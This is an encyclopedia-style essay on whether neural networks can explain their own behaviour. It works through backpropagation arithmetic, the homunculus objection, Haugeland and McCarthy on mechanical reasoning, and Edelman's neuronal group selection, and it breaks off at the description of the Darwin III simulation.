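# Whether Neural Networks Can Explain Their Own Behaviour: The Homunculus and Control Objections

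## Neural networks, explanation and the homunculus

An artificial neural network is a system of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit has a numerical activation, which it passes to other units through these connections. The network learns through changes to the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes connectionism as a movement in cognitive science whose members hope to explain intellectual abilities using such networks. On the rival classical view, the mind is like a digital computer that processes a symbolic language. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that neuron-like units could carry out logical calculations. Interest in neural networks declined around 1970 and returned in the 1980s with a better learning method.

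Critics in the 1980s and 1990s objected that neural networks worked, or made sense, only because of an agent the theory left out, who had chosen the categories, steered the learning or read a meaning into the numbers. The philosopher John Haugeland, the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and the neural-network researcher Asim Roy each made a different version of this objection. Philosophers call such an agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man". Judging the objection requires knowing what a network does and why a homunculus undermines an explanation.

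### How a network computes and learns

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes an example network that classifies animals. Each input unit stands for a characteristic, such as having hooves, and takes the value 1 if the animal has it and 0 if not. Each output unit stands for a kind of animal. If every input unit connects to every output unit, two layers of 100 units each need 10,000 weights. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it.

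An output unit first adds up what reaches it. With input activations a₁, a₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, its net input is

net = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

and its own activation is y = f(net), where f is the activation function. The simplest choice for f is a step: the unit gives 1 if the net input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.65, a net input of 0.7 turns the unit on and one of 0.2 leaves it off. A common alternative is the logistic function, f(net) = 1/(1 + e^(−net)), which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. Smoothness matters for learning, because a small change in a weight then makes a small change in the output, and calculus gives its size and direction.

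Learning from error also requires a target, t, the output that the unit should have given. A standard measure of the error is E = ½(t − y)². The gradient records how fast E changes as each weight changes, and a gradient step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers E. For a logistic unit the step is

change in wᵢ = η (t − y) y(1 − y) aᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the modeller picks. The term (t − y) gives the direction and size of the miss, y(1 − y) is the slope of the logistic function at that point, and aᵢ confines the change to connections that carried some activity. (The older "delta rule" leaves out the slope, which is correct for a unit whose output simply equals its net input.)

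Suppose the input describes a horse, which has hooves (1), eats grass (1) and has no fangs (0). The weights from these three inputs to the "horse" unit are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3. The net input is 0.7 and the output about 0.668, while the target is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight on each active connection increases by 0.5 × 0.332 × 0.222 × 1, or about 0.037. The first two weights become 0.537 and 0.237, and the weight from "fangs" doesn't change. Given the same horse again, the unit now produces 0.684, and the error has dropped from 0.055 to 0.050. This is a tiny improvement, and training typically takes hundreds of thousands of such rounds. The calculation uses only numbers, and the person who prepared the examples decided that this unit stands for horses and that 1 was the right answer.

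Networks with only an input and an output layer cannot compute some simple functions, a limit that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made famous in 1969. One example is the "exclusive or" of two inputs, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. A single step unit with threshold θ cannot compute it. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must come on when either input alone is 1, so each weight must exceed θ. The sum of the weights then also exceeds θ, so the unit wrongly comes on when both inputs are 1. A layer of hidden units between input and output solves the problem. One hidden unit comes on if at least one input is on, and another comes on only if both are. The first excites the output unit and the second inhibits it.

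The trouble was how to train such a layer, since no one supplies a target for a hidden unit. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out a procedure that became the standard answer. It passes the error backwards. Write δ for an output unit's error signal, (t − y) y(1 − y). A hidden unit with activation h, whose outgoing weights are v₁, v₂ and so on, gets the signal

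δ(hidden) = h(1 − h) × (v₁δ₁ + v₂δ₂ + …)

so that it answers for the errors downstream in proportion to its influence on them. Each weight into the hidden unit then changes by η × δ(hidden) × aᵢ, and the same calculation repeats for any earlier layers. According to *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, hidden units trained in this way come to represent important features of the task, although nobody assigned those features to them. That is the strongest card the connectionists held against the charge that designers put all the categories in by hand. Much hangs on the word "represent", however. A researcher may find that a hidden unit responds to some property of the input, and it is a further claim that the unit stands for that property within the network's own workings.

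A language model is the same kind of network at a much larger scale, trained to predict the next piece of text. Jeffrey Elman described a predecessor in 1991, a network that predicted the next word in sentences built from a 23-word vocabulary. It fed its hidden activations back in with each new word, which gave it a rudimentary memory, and it learned to make verbs agree with distant subjects despite other nouns in between. Present-day models arrange their layers differently, have billions of weights or more, and usually undergo further training to follow instructions, but their units still compute weighted sums and gradient steps still set the weights. The target in next-word prediction is the word that actually came next, so nobody needs to label the examples, though people wrote most of the text.

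### Three questions in one

The question "Can neural networks explain behaviour?" may be about people, about a particular machine, or about what that machine can tell us. A network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained in 1986 to form the past tense of English verbs helps distinguish these meanings.

One question is whether a network model explains a mental ability. The past-tense network learned 460 verbs in about 200 training rounds, during which it produced forms such as "broked", the kind of error children also make. Its admirers took this resemblance as a sign that children learn similarly. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied that the network lacked the general rule, because it did poorly on some regular verbs it had not been trained on. The two sides disagree about whether the network resembles children in the right respects.

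Whether a researcher can explain a given network is a separate question. Rumelhart and McClelland could inspect every weight in their network, but a complete list of weights does not explain what the weights compute together. Even a full explanation of how the network forms the past tense would not show that children form it the same way, and it might lead a researcher to conclude that no child does.

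Another question is whether a network can give a true account of itself. The past-tense network could give no account at all, because it could output only verb forms. A language model can write whole paragraphs about how it reached an answer, and those paragraphs may be false even when the answer is right. People, too, often have skills they cannot explain. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the example of a wit who makes good jokes and detects bad ones but cannot cite the maxims by which he does either. Similarly, a network's failure to describe its method correctly, or at all, would not by itself show that it lacks the ability in question.

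### Who looks at the inner picture?

The homunculus fallacy is easiest to see in theories of vision. Light from an object forms an image at the back of the eye. A theory commits the fallacy if it explains seeing by saying that something in the brain looks at this image. Looking at an image is itself a case of seeing, so the explanation is circular. If the inner viewer also sees by means of an image, another viewer is needed to look at that image, and so on without end.

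As early as 1637, in *Optics*, Descartes denied that we see because the picture in the brain resembles the object, "as if there were yet other eyes within our brain". He held that the movements composing the picture act directly on the soul and need not resemble what it perceives. A blow to the eye, for example, makes people see sparks in the dark. Yet he also wrote that the soul sees, not the eye, so his account still had an inner observer.

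The way someone poses a problem can hide a mistake of this kind. Keil's *Homunkulismus in den Kognitionswissenschaften* gives the example of asking why we see things the right way up when the image on the retina is upside down. Keil argues that nothing needs to turn the image back, because nobody inside the head is looking at the retina. He recounts that Johannes Kepler at first supposed a second lens must do this. Keil finds a less obvious case in David Marr's 1982 theory of vision, in which the visual system converts the retinal pattern step by step into a description of objects in space. He complains that Marr never specifies to whom the description is given.

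Anthony Kenny coined the name "homunculus fallacy" in 1971 for applying words that fit whole human beings to things that are not enough like them. Keil prefers a test that does not depend on where ordinary language permits a word. On his test, no one can explain an ability by finding a part of the system that has the same ability. He adds that people accused of the fallacy seldom believe in a little man, but are charged with using words that only such a belief would justify. This version of the charge is the one that threatens connectionism, since connectionists do not include a homunculus in their network diagrams.

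Ryle had made a regress argument of the same form about intelligent action. He was attacking the doctrine that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable rule, as when a chef recites a recipe to himself before cooking. But considering a rule can itself be done intelligently or stupidly. A hero about to save a drowning man must think of a moral imperative rather than a recipe, and the doctrine implies that this sensible choice would require an earlier act of considering how to choose. Applying the rule raises the same problem, because a rule is general and the situation is particular. A soldier who endorses every principle of Clausewitz may still be a poor general. If every intelligent act required an earlier one, no one could ever begin. Ryle did not deny that people often plan. His argument defeats only the claim that all intelligence comes from prior planning, so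 it leaves room for a system in which some performances are intelligent because of how they are carried out, with no inner instructor.

Some endless series are harmless. Every natural number has a successor, for example, and this causes no problem for arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* describes a more troubling case, in which Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on for ever. We can say where each person got the sugar, but not why there is any sugar in the series at all. The encyclopedia sets out the philosopher Ricki Bliss's view that whether a regress is vicious depends on what one wanted to explain. On this view, the regress can explain why each member has a property, but not why anything has that property at all, because every step presupposes it.

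By this standard the regress of inner viewers is vicious, because a theory of vision is meant to explain how anything sees at all. Ryle's regress has a second defect, unrelated to explanation, because the hero would have to complete infinitely many acts of reflection before entering the water.

The standard also shows where the homunculus charge goes too far. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor objects that scientists often ascribe the same capacity to a whole and to its parts. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and planets rotate partly because the nuclei of their atoms do. She argues that such repetition is not in itself an error, and she sees no reason to treat psychological capacities as an exception. She seems right about repetition, but her examples don't undermine Keil's test, because the rotation of nuclei helps to explain why a planet rotates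 without explaining what rotation is. Giving a part the same ability as the whole is a fault only in a theory meant to explain the ability itself. Daniel Dennett tries to explain the ability without this fault by dividing the work among ever more stupid helpers until none needs any intelligence.

### Supplier, controller, reader

A hidden agent could do three jobs for a network. As supplier, it would provide the categories by specifying what the input and output units stand for and which answers count as correct. As controller, it would steer the process, for instance by choosing the number of units and the learning rate, presenting the examples and deciding when to stop. As reader, it would interpret the activity, taking 0.684 on a certain unit to mean "probably a horse". The division is this reference's own way of organising the objections, and a single critic may have more than one job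 in mind.

In the animal classifier, a human modeller does all three jobs. This creates no regress, because she is outside the network and nobody claims that it explains her. The problem arises when someone offers the network as a model of a mind. A child's brain has no modeller, so either it manages without these jobs or something in the brain does them. If something in the brain does them, the objection's force depends on how much ability each job requires. Computing t − y is subtraction, which a very simple mechanism can do. Knowing that t should be 1 because the animal is a horse seems much closer to the ability the model was meant to explain. Positing a controller in the brain may therefore be harmless, even if positing a supplier of targets is not. Some learning rules need no targets. Hebb's 1949 rule, for example, strengthens the connection between two units that are active together,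 although in a model someone has still chosen what the input units respond to.

The reader's job is the one most relevant to whether a network can give a true account of itself. An engineer may interpret a unit's activity as meaning "horse" even though that activity may not serve that function in the network. For a report to come from the network's own state, the activity that the engineer interprets must help produce the report, and it must do so by serving as an indication of the state that the report describes.

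## Haugeland on how a mechanism can reason

An engineer who takes an activation of 0.684 to mean "probably a horse" is thinking about horses, but the circuits that computed the number are not. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), John Haugeland turned the question of whether a machine built entirely from such circuits could still reason into a paradox. He was writing about digital computers that manipulate symbols, an approach he named "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", or GOFAI. His solution is also relevant to neural networks because it describes how a machine could handle meanings with no one inside to read them.

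### The paradox of mechanical reason

Haugeland starts from an idea of Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning is a kind of reckoning. A course page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi reproduces the opening steps of the paradox that Haugeland drew from it. In full, the argument goes:

1. Reasoning is the manipulation of meaningful symbols according to rational rules.
2. Something must therefore carry out the manipulations.
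3. This manipulator either pays attention to what the symbols and rules mean, or it doesn't.
4. If it pays attention to meanings, it can't be wholly mechanical, because meanings exert no physical force.
5. If it ignores meanings, its manipulations aren't reasoning, because what is reasonable depends on what the symbols mean.
6. So nothing mechanical can reason.

The word "horse" on a punched card affects a machine through the positions of the holes, and the same holes would have the same effect if the word meant "table". This is why one might deny that a mechanism can attend to meanings. Yet reasoning seems to require attending to them. Someone who shuffles cards printed in a language she cannot read might happen to lay out a valid proof, but we wouldn't say that she had reasoned her way to its conclusion.

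In an earlier essay, *Semantic Engines* (1981), Haugeland described a tempting but circular explanation of reasoning, in which an active rule-applier in the head understands both our thoughts and the rules of reason, and directs the thoughts "like a traffic cop". It is tempting partly because people have to work at being reasonable and often fail, whereas particles obey the laws of physics without effort and without fail. Applying a rule of reason correctly also depends on what one's thoughts mean, so it seems to require something that understands them. But this rule-applier would be a homunculus, which makes the explanation circular in the same way as theories of vision that posit an inner viewer.

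Haugeland thought that a chess computer breaks this circle. We explain its play partly by citing the rules of chess and rules of thumb for picking good moves. Yet nobody supposes that it contains an unexplained "compunculus", Haugeland's joke name for a homunculus in a computer.

### Interpreted formal systems

Haugeland's solution is to deny that a manipulator must attend to meanings for its manipulations to count as reasoning. Whether a manipulation is reasonable depends on what the symbols mean, but this only requires the manipulation to fit those meanings. It can do so even if the manipulator has no access to them.

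The argument relies on the notion of a formal system, a game of moving tokens according to rules. The tokens, their starting arrangement and the moves the rules allow are enough to define one. Haugeland requires such a system to be digital, in the sense that nothing outside the game affects it, the position and the legality of a move are never ambiguous, and a player can check any move in finitely many steps. Chess, unlike courtship, meets these conditions. He says a computer is an automatic formal system, which is a physical device that moves the tokens by itself.

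So far the tokens mean nothing. An interpretation assigns them meanings, and under some interpretations the rules preserve truth, meaning that if all the existing tokens are true, any token the rules let you add is also true.

A very small example shows how this works. The tokens are rows made from the letter "o", a plus sign and an equals sign. The starting row is

o + o = oo

There are two permitted moves. One copies a row and adds an "o" to the first and last groups, and the other copies a row and adds an "o" to the second and last groups. Starting from "o + o = oo", the first move gives "oo + o = ooo", and the second then gives "oo + oo = oooo". A stamping machine could do this by printing in the right places, and no part of it would need to know any arithmetic. If each group stands for the number of letters in it, the starting row means 1 + 1 = 2, which is true. Each move adds one to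 both sides, so a true equation always leads to another, and the machine prints only truths about addition however long it runs. Haugeland's slogan for this is "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". He calls such a device a "semantic engine", a term he borrows from Daniel Dennett.

One might reply that the meaning is entirely in the eye of whoever chose the interpretation. Haugeland's answer is a code puzzle. Imagine a device that prints strings such as these:

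=5=1÷
71÷92×
84−1×5=

The three strings look like gibberish, but their characters may not have their usual meanings. There are over a trillion ways to shuffle the meanings of the ten digits and five signs. With one shuffle, the strings read 9 ÷ 9 = 8, 1 = 83 + 7 and 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9, which have the form of equations but are false. With another, "=" means one, "5" means plus, "1" means equals, "÷" means two, and so on, and the strings read 1 + 1 = 2, 9 = 27 ÷ 3 and 8 − 4 = 3 + 1, which are all true.

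Haugeland gives reasons for thinking that the last scheme is a discovery and not a whim. Schemes that make all the output true are extremely rare. This one also lets us predict later output. If the device prints "7401", which means "9 − 6 =" under the scheme, the next character should be "×", which means three. Nobody could have guessed that from the shapes. A scheme that makes the output wildly false throughout isn't really an interpretation, because to interpret something is to make sense of it.

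This seems right but incomplete, because sometimes more than one interpretation makes every row true. In the "o" game, each letter could also stand for two, or for a litre of water. The first row would then mean that 2 + 2 = 4, or that a litre and another litre make two litres, and every later row would still be true. The pattern of moves rules out subjects with a different structure, but something else has to connect the tokens with numbers rather than water.

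When a machine deals with the world, Haugeland uses its transducers to limit how its tokens can be interpreted. Transducers are devices that turn physical events into tokens or tokens into behaviour. If a certain token appears whenever a rabbit runs past, it is a mistake to interpret it as a report of a flaming giraffe. His conditions also include drawing obvious conclusions and answering the question asked. If a system is asked for the capital of Illinois, "Chicago" is wrong but makes more sense than a correct sum. Haugeland concedes that he knows of no satisfactory account of what "making sense" is, and he calls the problem one of the deepest that cognitive science faces.

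Haugeland's account of how a machine chooses is relevant to the controller's job. A chess player typically has 30 to 35 legal moves, so the rules alone don't determine what a machine will do. Haugeland splits the machine into one part that lists the legal moves and another that chooses among them. The chooser can't examine every possibility, since looking five full moves ahead would involve about a quadrillion. Narrowing the options to three at each stage would leave only 59,049, so the chooser needs rules of thumb, such as never trading a queen for a pawn. These rules sometimes lead to a bad move, but the machine can follow them without error. A mechanism can therefore do the choosing with no agent inside, though in a chess program a human programmer wrote the rules of thumb.

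### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in a February 1987 draft review of Haugeland's 1985 book that Haugeland had got the "very idea" of AI essentially correct. By the 6 March version, he had decided that Haugeland had got it wrong, though he still called the book excellent. He objected that Haugeland treated AI as a theory of how people think. McCarthy saw AI as a branch of computer science concerned with how a machine should achieve goals given limited information and computing power. He thought its underlying claim, that computation can produce intelligent behaviour, could be true even if human thinking depended partly on hormones or other non-digital processes.

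In his working notes for the review, McCarthy also addressed the paradox. Next to Haugeland's statement that a manipulator which ignores meanings can't be reasoning, he asked whether a pocket calculator pays attention to the meanings of numbers, and whether the HP-28C does, a calculator with an explicit rule that the order of terms doesn't matter. He liked to pose puzzles about the mind for devices simple enough to understand completely. One was whether the fact that 7 + 8 = 15 makes a calculator print 15. He compared this to asking whether thoughts have any causal role in human beings, and expected neither question to be fruitful.

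McCarthy then points to a regress from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. Achilles has two premises, A and "if A then Z", and wants the Tortoise to accept Z. The Tortoise accepts both premises but asks Achilles to write down a third, which states that if both are true then Z is true. Achilles does, and the Tortoise accepts that too but asks for a fourth premise covering all three. However many rules Achilles writes down, someone still has to draw the conclusion. McCarthy says that at some point "the logic must be built into the machinery".

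Gilbert Ryle's argument about the hero on the river bank had the same structure. It supports Haugeland's solution more than it damages it, because McCarthy aimed it at a step of the paradox that Haugeland gives up. Both men conclude that, at the bottom level, a mechanism makes the move without relying on the move's meaning.

McCarthy also compares understanding one's own thoughts to metamathematics, in which mathematicians prove things about a system of proof. One can always climb another level, he says, but one won't have understood the thoughts at the highest level one reaches, because one hasn't taken the time to climb again. On this picture, a machine can explain some of its reasoning without explaining the reasoning that went into the explanation, and the regress would be vicious only if self-understanding had to be complete.

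### Borrowed meaning

Even under a perfect interpretation, the machine's symbols might have only the meaning that people give them. Philosophers call being about something "intentionality". A smoke signal is about an approaching army only because people agreed to use it that way, so its intentionality is derivative. Haugeland introduced the contrast between derivative and original intentionality, where original intentionality does not come from anything else that already has meaning.

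In *Semantic Engines* he doubts that this contrast rules machines out. A book takes no notice of what is written in it, which is one reason we attribute its claims to the author. A robot that acted on its opinions, defended them against attack and revised them when evidence contradicted them would be very different, and we would have good grounds for calling the opinions its own. Unlike the book, such a robot can use its symbols, and Haugeland posits no inner reader to account for this. He thinks it more promising to argue that machines of this type would never behave that well.

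In a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland says that GOFAI failed for practical reasons, and he rejects John Searle's "Chinese room" objection. Searle imagines himself in a room, following English instructions for answering Chinese sentences, and argues that he would not understand Chinese however good the answers were. Haugeland agrees but considers this irrelevant, because nobody had proposed that the processor would understand Chinese, only that the whole system might. He locates the practical problem in finding relevant facts. To translate "The box was in the pen", a system must identify size as the relevant fact about boxes and pens, and searching through combinations of stored facts soon becomes unmanageable. Language models now translate such sentences routinely, so this failure counts against the symbolic method and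 not against machines in general.

But Haugeland had also come to believe that the distinctively human kind of original intentionality requires responsibility. He thought a claim is about things only if it can be wrong about them and someone cares if it is. Scientists, for instance, put their theories at risk and may have to give them up. He was "quite confident" that computational machines cannot take responsibility in this way, because a computer cannot refuse to execute its highest-priority program as a person can refuse to follow a rule.

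This is the closest he comes to an objection that would cover networks, since they too run on computers, but it is weaker than it looks. A processor can't refuse an instruction, but his own reply to Searle was that the whole may have abilities that the processor lacks. When a language model declines a request, the hardware still executes every instruction. That doesn't make the model responsible, but it shows that the argument from execution applies to the wrong level. Haugeland considers whether human refusal might also be a case of following a higher-priority rule. He calls this absurd "and even vile", which is a weak argument against it.

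### Explaining a system by its organised parts

Showing that a mechanism could reason does not explain how a particular one does. In *The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism* (1978), Haugeland held that cognitivists use a distinctive style of explanation, which he called systematic. Cognitivism is roughly the view that we can explain intelligent behaviour only by appeal to internal processes of rational thought, in a broad sense of "rational".

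A physicist can explain a planet's orbit by deriving it from a law and some measurements. Giving a systematic explanation means identifying a system's parts, describing what each can do, and showing how they cooperate to give the whole an ability that no part has. An explanation based only on how the parts are arranged is not systematic. For example, a bundle of glass fibres carries an image because the fibres keep the same order from end to end, but they all do the same thing. In a car engine, the fuel pump, valves and spark plugs do different jobs, and each is useless without the others.

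The chess machine also has a systematic explanation, but its parts handle meaningful items. One part takes a position and returns the legal moves, and the other chooses one of them. We can explain each part by simpler ones, as Dennett does when he divides an intelligent agent into stupid helpers. Eventually the explanation must reach the physical machine. Engineers can take it that far for a computer because they wrote the programs that make one type of machine behave like another, but no one has comparable documentation for the brain.

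In *Connectionist explanation*, Paul Verschure credits Haugeland's 1978 paper with naming this gap the problem of complete reduction. He describes it as the problem of how to relate a description of psychological processes in terms of rules and representations to a symbol-free description of brain mechanisms. He says cognitivists set the problem aside, reasoning that because the same program can run on many kinds of hardware, students of the mind needn't worry about the brain.

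Verschure thinks this leaves cognitivists with a problem, because they must explain where the rules and symbols came from. A computer gets them from its programmer, but a child has no programmer, so Verschure argues that cognitivists have to fall back on evolution and treat the symbols as innate. He also reports that Allen Newell, a leading cognitivist, admitted that his approach assumes the meaning of symbols without explaining it. These objections are Verschure's own, but they fit the gap in the "o" game, where the moves did not settle whether the game was about numbers or water. Connectionists such as Paul Smolensky hoped to close the gap with a level of description between symbols and neurons. Verschure concludes from his analysis of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, that they had not succeeded.

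There may be less to reduce than Verschure supposes. McCarthy's 1978 comments on Haugeland's paper distinguish two forms of cognitivism. Performance cognitivism holds that the mechanism carries out a deduction. Competence cognitivism holds only that the output follows from the input as a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever process the mechanism uses. If the brain produces a result faster than it could carry out the deduction, that refutes only performance cognitivism. McCarthy accepted the performance version for some mental phenomena and the competence version for many more.

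McCarthy found moods the hardest of Haugeland's challenges. If melancholy is simply a high concentration of some chemical in the blood, which he calls "melancholine", we need to explain how a chemical could change which goals seem worth pursuing. It might make gloomy thoughts come to mind more often. Or it might produce an inner sentence, "I am melancholy", which the person then uses as a premise, perhaps with the rule that melancholy people should list what could go wrong. McCarthy found this second proposal implausible as a description of how melancholy feels. The difference matters for self-knowledge because in the first proposal the state affects reasoning without giving the reasoner any information about it, whereas in the second it causes a statement about itself.

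### Carrying the solution over to networks

A network does not look like one of Haugeland's formal systems. Such systems need tokens with no borderline cases, which he illustrates with two ways of keeping track of money at poker. With chips worth a hundred, ten and one, a player can bet exactly 613. With tablespoons of coloured sand, a 2 per cent error in measuring the six hundreds is worth four times as much as the three ones, so the ones are too small to matter. Activations resemble the sand. The horse unit gave 0.668 before a training step and 0.684 after it, and there is no rule for deciding whether these are the same token or different ones.

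Most networks, however, run on digital computers, which represent activations by exact numerals. The program is then an automatic formal system after all, and each of its internal steps has a clear interpretation, but only in terms of weights and sums. The result 0.684 can be correct, to within rounding, for those weights and inputs, and the network may still have misidentified the animal. Whether something counts as a mistake depends on the intended result. Haugeland makes a similar point about chess computers, which can follow their internal rules perfectly and lose the game.

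The interpretation in terms of animals covers much less of the network. The designers say what the input and output units stand for, but there is no agreed interpretation of the individual hidden units. The network can still be interpreted by Haugeland's 1981 standard, which requires only that a system's outputs make reasonable sense given its inputs and other outputs. Its answers can therefore make sense without anyone inside the network reading the hidden activations, and to that extent Haugeland's solution carries over.

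The explanation of why the answers are right doesn't carry over to neural networks. In the "o" game, each step turns truths into truths, which anyone can check from the two rules. We can't check a network's steps from input to hidden layer to output in the same way, as inferences about horses. Its answers tend to be right because training reduced the error on examples that already had correct targets, and nothing guarantees that it will do as well on new examples. In McCarthy's terms, the network may have the competence without a deductive performance underlying it.

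Haugeland wrote about neural networks without raising the homunculus objection. In "What Is Mind Design?" (1997) he describes connectionist systems as collections of simple interacting units with no central processor or controller and no separate memory. "Representational Genera" (1991) is more useful on the hidden units. There he suggests that a system represents a feature of the world when it has to coordinate its behaviour with that feature, the feature isn't reliably present to it, and an internal state stands in for the feature and guides what the system does. The state must also belong to a general scheme in which other states could stand in for other things.

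Elman's word-predicting network, for example, sometimes has to predict a verb several words after its subject. If a pattern of hidden activation preserves the fact that the subject was plural and leads the network to predict a plural verb, the pattern stands in for the noun, which is no longer in the input. A pattern that accompanied plural subjects but had no effect on the predicted verb would not stand in for the noun, even if a researcher could easily read it. On this account, the only "reader" a representation needs is the rest of the network, whose later activity depends on it.

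Haugeland also argued in "Representational Genera" that kinds of representation differ in what they can be about. He distinguished logical representations, such as sentences, from iconic ones, such as pictures. More tentatively, he distinguished both from the distributed kind that connectionists proposed, in which many units together represent each thing. If he was right, some of what a network represents may have no exact equivalent in words, and its hidden units could still represent something even if they can't be read symbol by symbol.

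## Edelman on brains in a world without labels

Haugeland's "o" game needs no inner reader, but somebody had to make the letters and choose them as the tokens. Gerald Edelman thought that most of the work of intelligence was done by then. Light reaches an animal's eye without labels for the things in front of it. In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) accepts that the physical world obeys laws but denies that it comes divided into objects and events. A newborn animal has to inherit or create criteria for dividing it up according to its needs.

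A theory that starts from coded signals must therefore explain who made the code and who reads it. In *Real Brains and Artificial Intelligence*, George Reeke and Edelman (1988) make this objection to artificial intelligence in general. They cite a textbook by Patrick Winston, who held that the key to solving a problem is to find a representation that makes the right things explicit. They agree, but argue that finding the representation is the part that takes intelligence, and that the designer has already done it.

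Reeke and Edelman list five problems. A programmer has to choose a code for the information and write rules that define every category, so she supplies both. She also has to specify what the system will do for every combination of inputs, so she controls it. The strings of symbols it produces mean nothing within the system, so something must interpret them, and the intelligence then belongs to the interpreter. They call this the homunculus problem. Finally, brains exist although nobody programmed them. The homunculus problem seems the weakest of the five, because a program whose output moves an arm needs nobody to interpret that output. The problem of where the categories come from is much harder to dismiss.

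Edelman also took the way animals categorise things to count against the idea that the brain processes information. Patton and Parisi (1989) set out his argument in *Brains, computation, and selection*, a review of his 1987 book. Animals classify the same object differently in different contexts. They generalise from a few examples, as pigeons do when they respond to new photographs of fish after seeing some. And many categories have no defining feature, so a member needs only some of the features on a list. The last point, at least, does not count against the idea, since a step unit with three inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 comes on whenever at least two of three features are present.

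In a postscript to *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* (1992), Edelman contrasted the senses with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine reads a tape marked with unambiguous symbols from a finite set, whereas sensory signals vary continuously. A 1998 review of the book on a University of York website objects that a finite set of symbols still allows endless combinations, and that a digitally controlled screen can show a picture that looks continuous. Edelman also conflates ambiguity about a signal's value with ambiguity about its source. A digital camera records light as exact numbers without labelling where it came from, so a pixel value of 137 could come from a fish or a stone.

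### Unity without an executive

Edelman thought the unity of perception could also lead people to posit a homunculus. Different areas of the visual cortex specialise in colour, motion and form, yet we see one moving red ball. Neuroscientists call the question of how the brain combines these features the binding problem, and they have found no master area that does it. Edelman asks for a solution "without invoking preexisting instructions from a computer executive or a homunculus". In *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* (1992), he argues that the brain's maps interact "without any supervisors". A map is a sheet of neurons whose layout preserves some order in the signals it receives, such as positions on the retina.

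His group tested the idea in simulations. In one, two identical patterns of vertical bars overlapped while moving in different directions. The simulated neurons that responded to one pattern fired together, then fell silent while those that responded to the other fired. The correlations disappeared when the researchers disrupted the connections between neurons. An experimenter could tell from the timing which neurons went with which pattern, but that alone wouldn't show that the timing affected anything inside the network. A larger simulation, with nine areas for form, colour and motion, could distinguish two or more objects in a scene wherever they were. This suggests that the timing did affect the network's own processing.

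### What connectionists took from biology

Like Edelman, connectionists had given up writing rules, but Reeke and Edelman say that connectionist models only "look sideways to biology", taking terms from the brain and mathematics from physics. One model they criticise is the type of network associated with John Hopfield. Its units resemble the atoms of a spin glass, a disordered magnetic material, and its "energy" rises with the number of connected pairs of units in incompatible states. From any starting point, the network settles into a low-energy state, and these resting states serve as its memories.

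Reeke and Edelman object that a brain can't hold its input still while it waits to settle, that real connections between neurons run one way, and that human memories are not replicas. These objections apply only to some connectionist networks. The animal classifier, for instance, never settles, because activity passes through it once.

They also make the much broader complaint that some networks learn by having their output held at a desired value while a rule adjusts the weights, but nobody can set the output of an animal's brain this way. Back-propagation doesn't hold the output fixed, but somebody or something must still provide the target. Reeke and Edelman conclude that connectionists share the old assumption that categories are given.

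They also doubted that anyone could train a network in enough situations to give it common sense, because everyday life contains endless exceptions to exceptions. This looks too pessimistic now that language models have learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text. They proposed exposing a system to the world and letting it run, and training on a vast body of text is arguably closer to that than to the hand-written rules they had in mind.

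### Selection instead of instruction

Edelman took his alternative from immunology, the field in which he had shared a Nobel Prize in 1972. As Patton and Parisi recount, immunologists had widely accepted Linus Pauling's 1940 hypothesis that the body makes a single type of antibody, which each invader molds to fit. Edelman and his colleagues helped show that the body already has an enormous variety of antibodies, and that an invader selects the ones that happen to fit. An antibody can therefore match an invader even though the cells that made the antibody received no description of that invader.

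In 1978 he proposed that brains work in a similar way, a theory he called neuronal group selection. A neuronal group is a set of strongly interconnected neurons that tend to act together. Reeke and Edelman estimated that each group contains perhaps 50 to 10,000 neurons.

Groups of neurons start to differ while the brain is forming. Genes do not specify every connection, and cells divide, migrate, stick together and die partly by chance. Clancey (1993), in *The Biology of Consciousness*, repeats Edelman's figure that in some regions up to 70 per cent of the neurons die before the structure is complete. Edelman calls the resulting stock of groups with varied wiring the primary repertoire. Patton and Parisi objected that differences between individual brains might simply reflect genetic differences. Reeke and Edelman had an answer, since they also cite variation among genetically identical animals.

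Experience then strengthens some connections and weakens others, mostly without changing the wiring. A group of neurons that responded well to a pattern will respond more strongly when something similar appears. For this to work, the groups must overlap in what they respond to. If each responded to only one exact pattern, no brain could hold enough groups, and if each responded to almost everything, the animal would confuse different things. Edelman calls the compromise degeneracy, meaning that several groups respond more or less well to any given stimulus.

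Edelman's theory also relies on reentry, the continual two-way signalling between maps along many parallel connections. Patton and Parisi give the example of a firecracker. The flash activates groups in one part of the brain and the bang activates groups in another, and the links between these groups grow stronger because they are active together. Edelman calls two maps joined like this a classification couple. Each samples the world differently, and together they can make distinctions that neither could make alone.

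In Edelman's theory, some responses become better than others because of value systems, which are inborn structures that register whether the result of an action was good for the animal. One of his examples is that seeing is better than not seeing. A working model implements this by strengthening the connections that were active just before the centre of the retina became strongly active.

### Darwin III

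Edelman's group built these ingredients into a simulated animal called Darwin III. It stays in one place and has a movable eye and a four-jointed arm with a sense of touch. According to Clancey, its nervous system has 50 maps, about 50,000 cells and over 620,000 connections. Objects of various shapes move past it at random.

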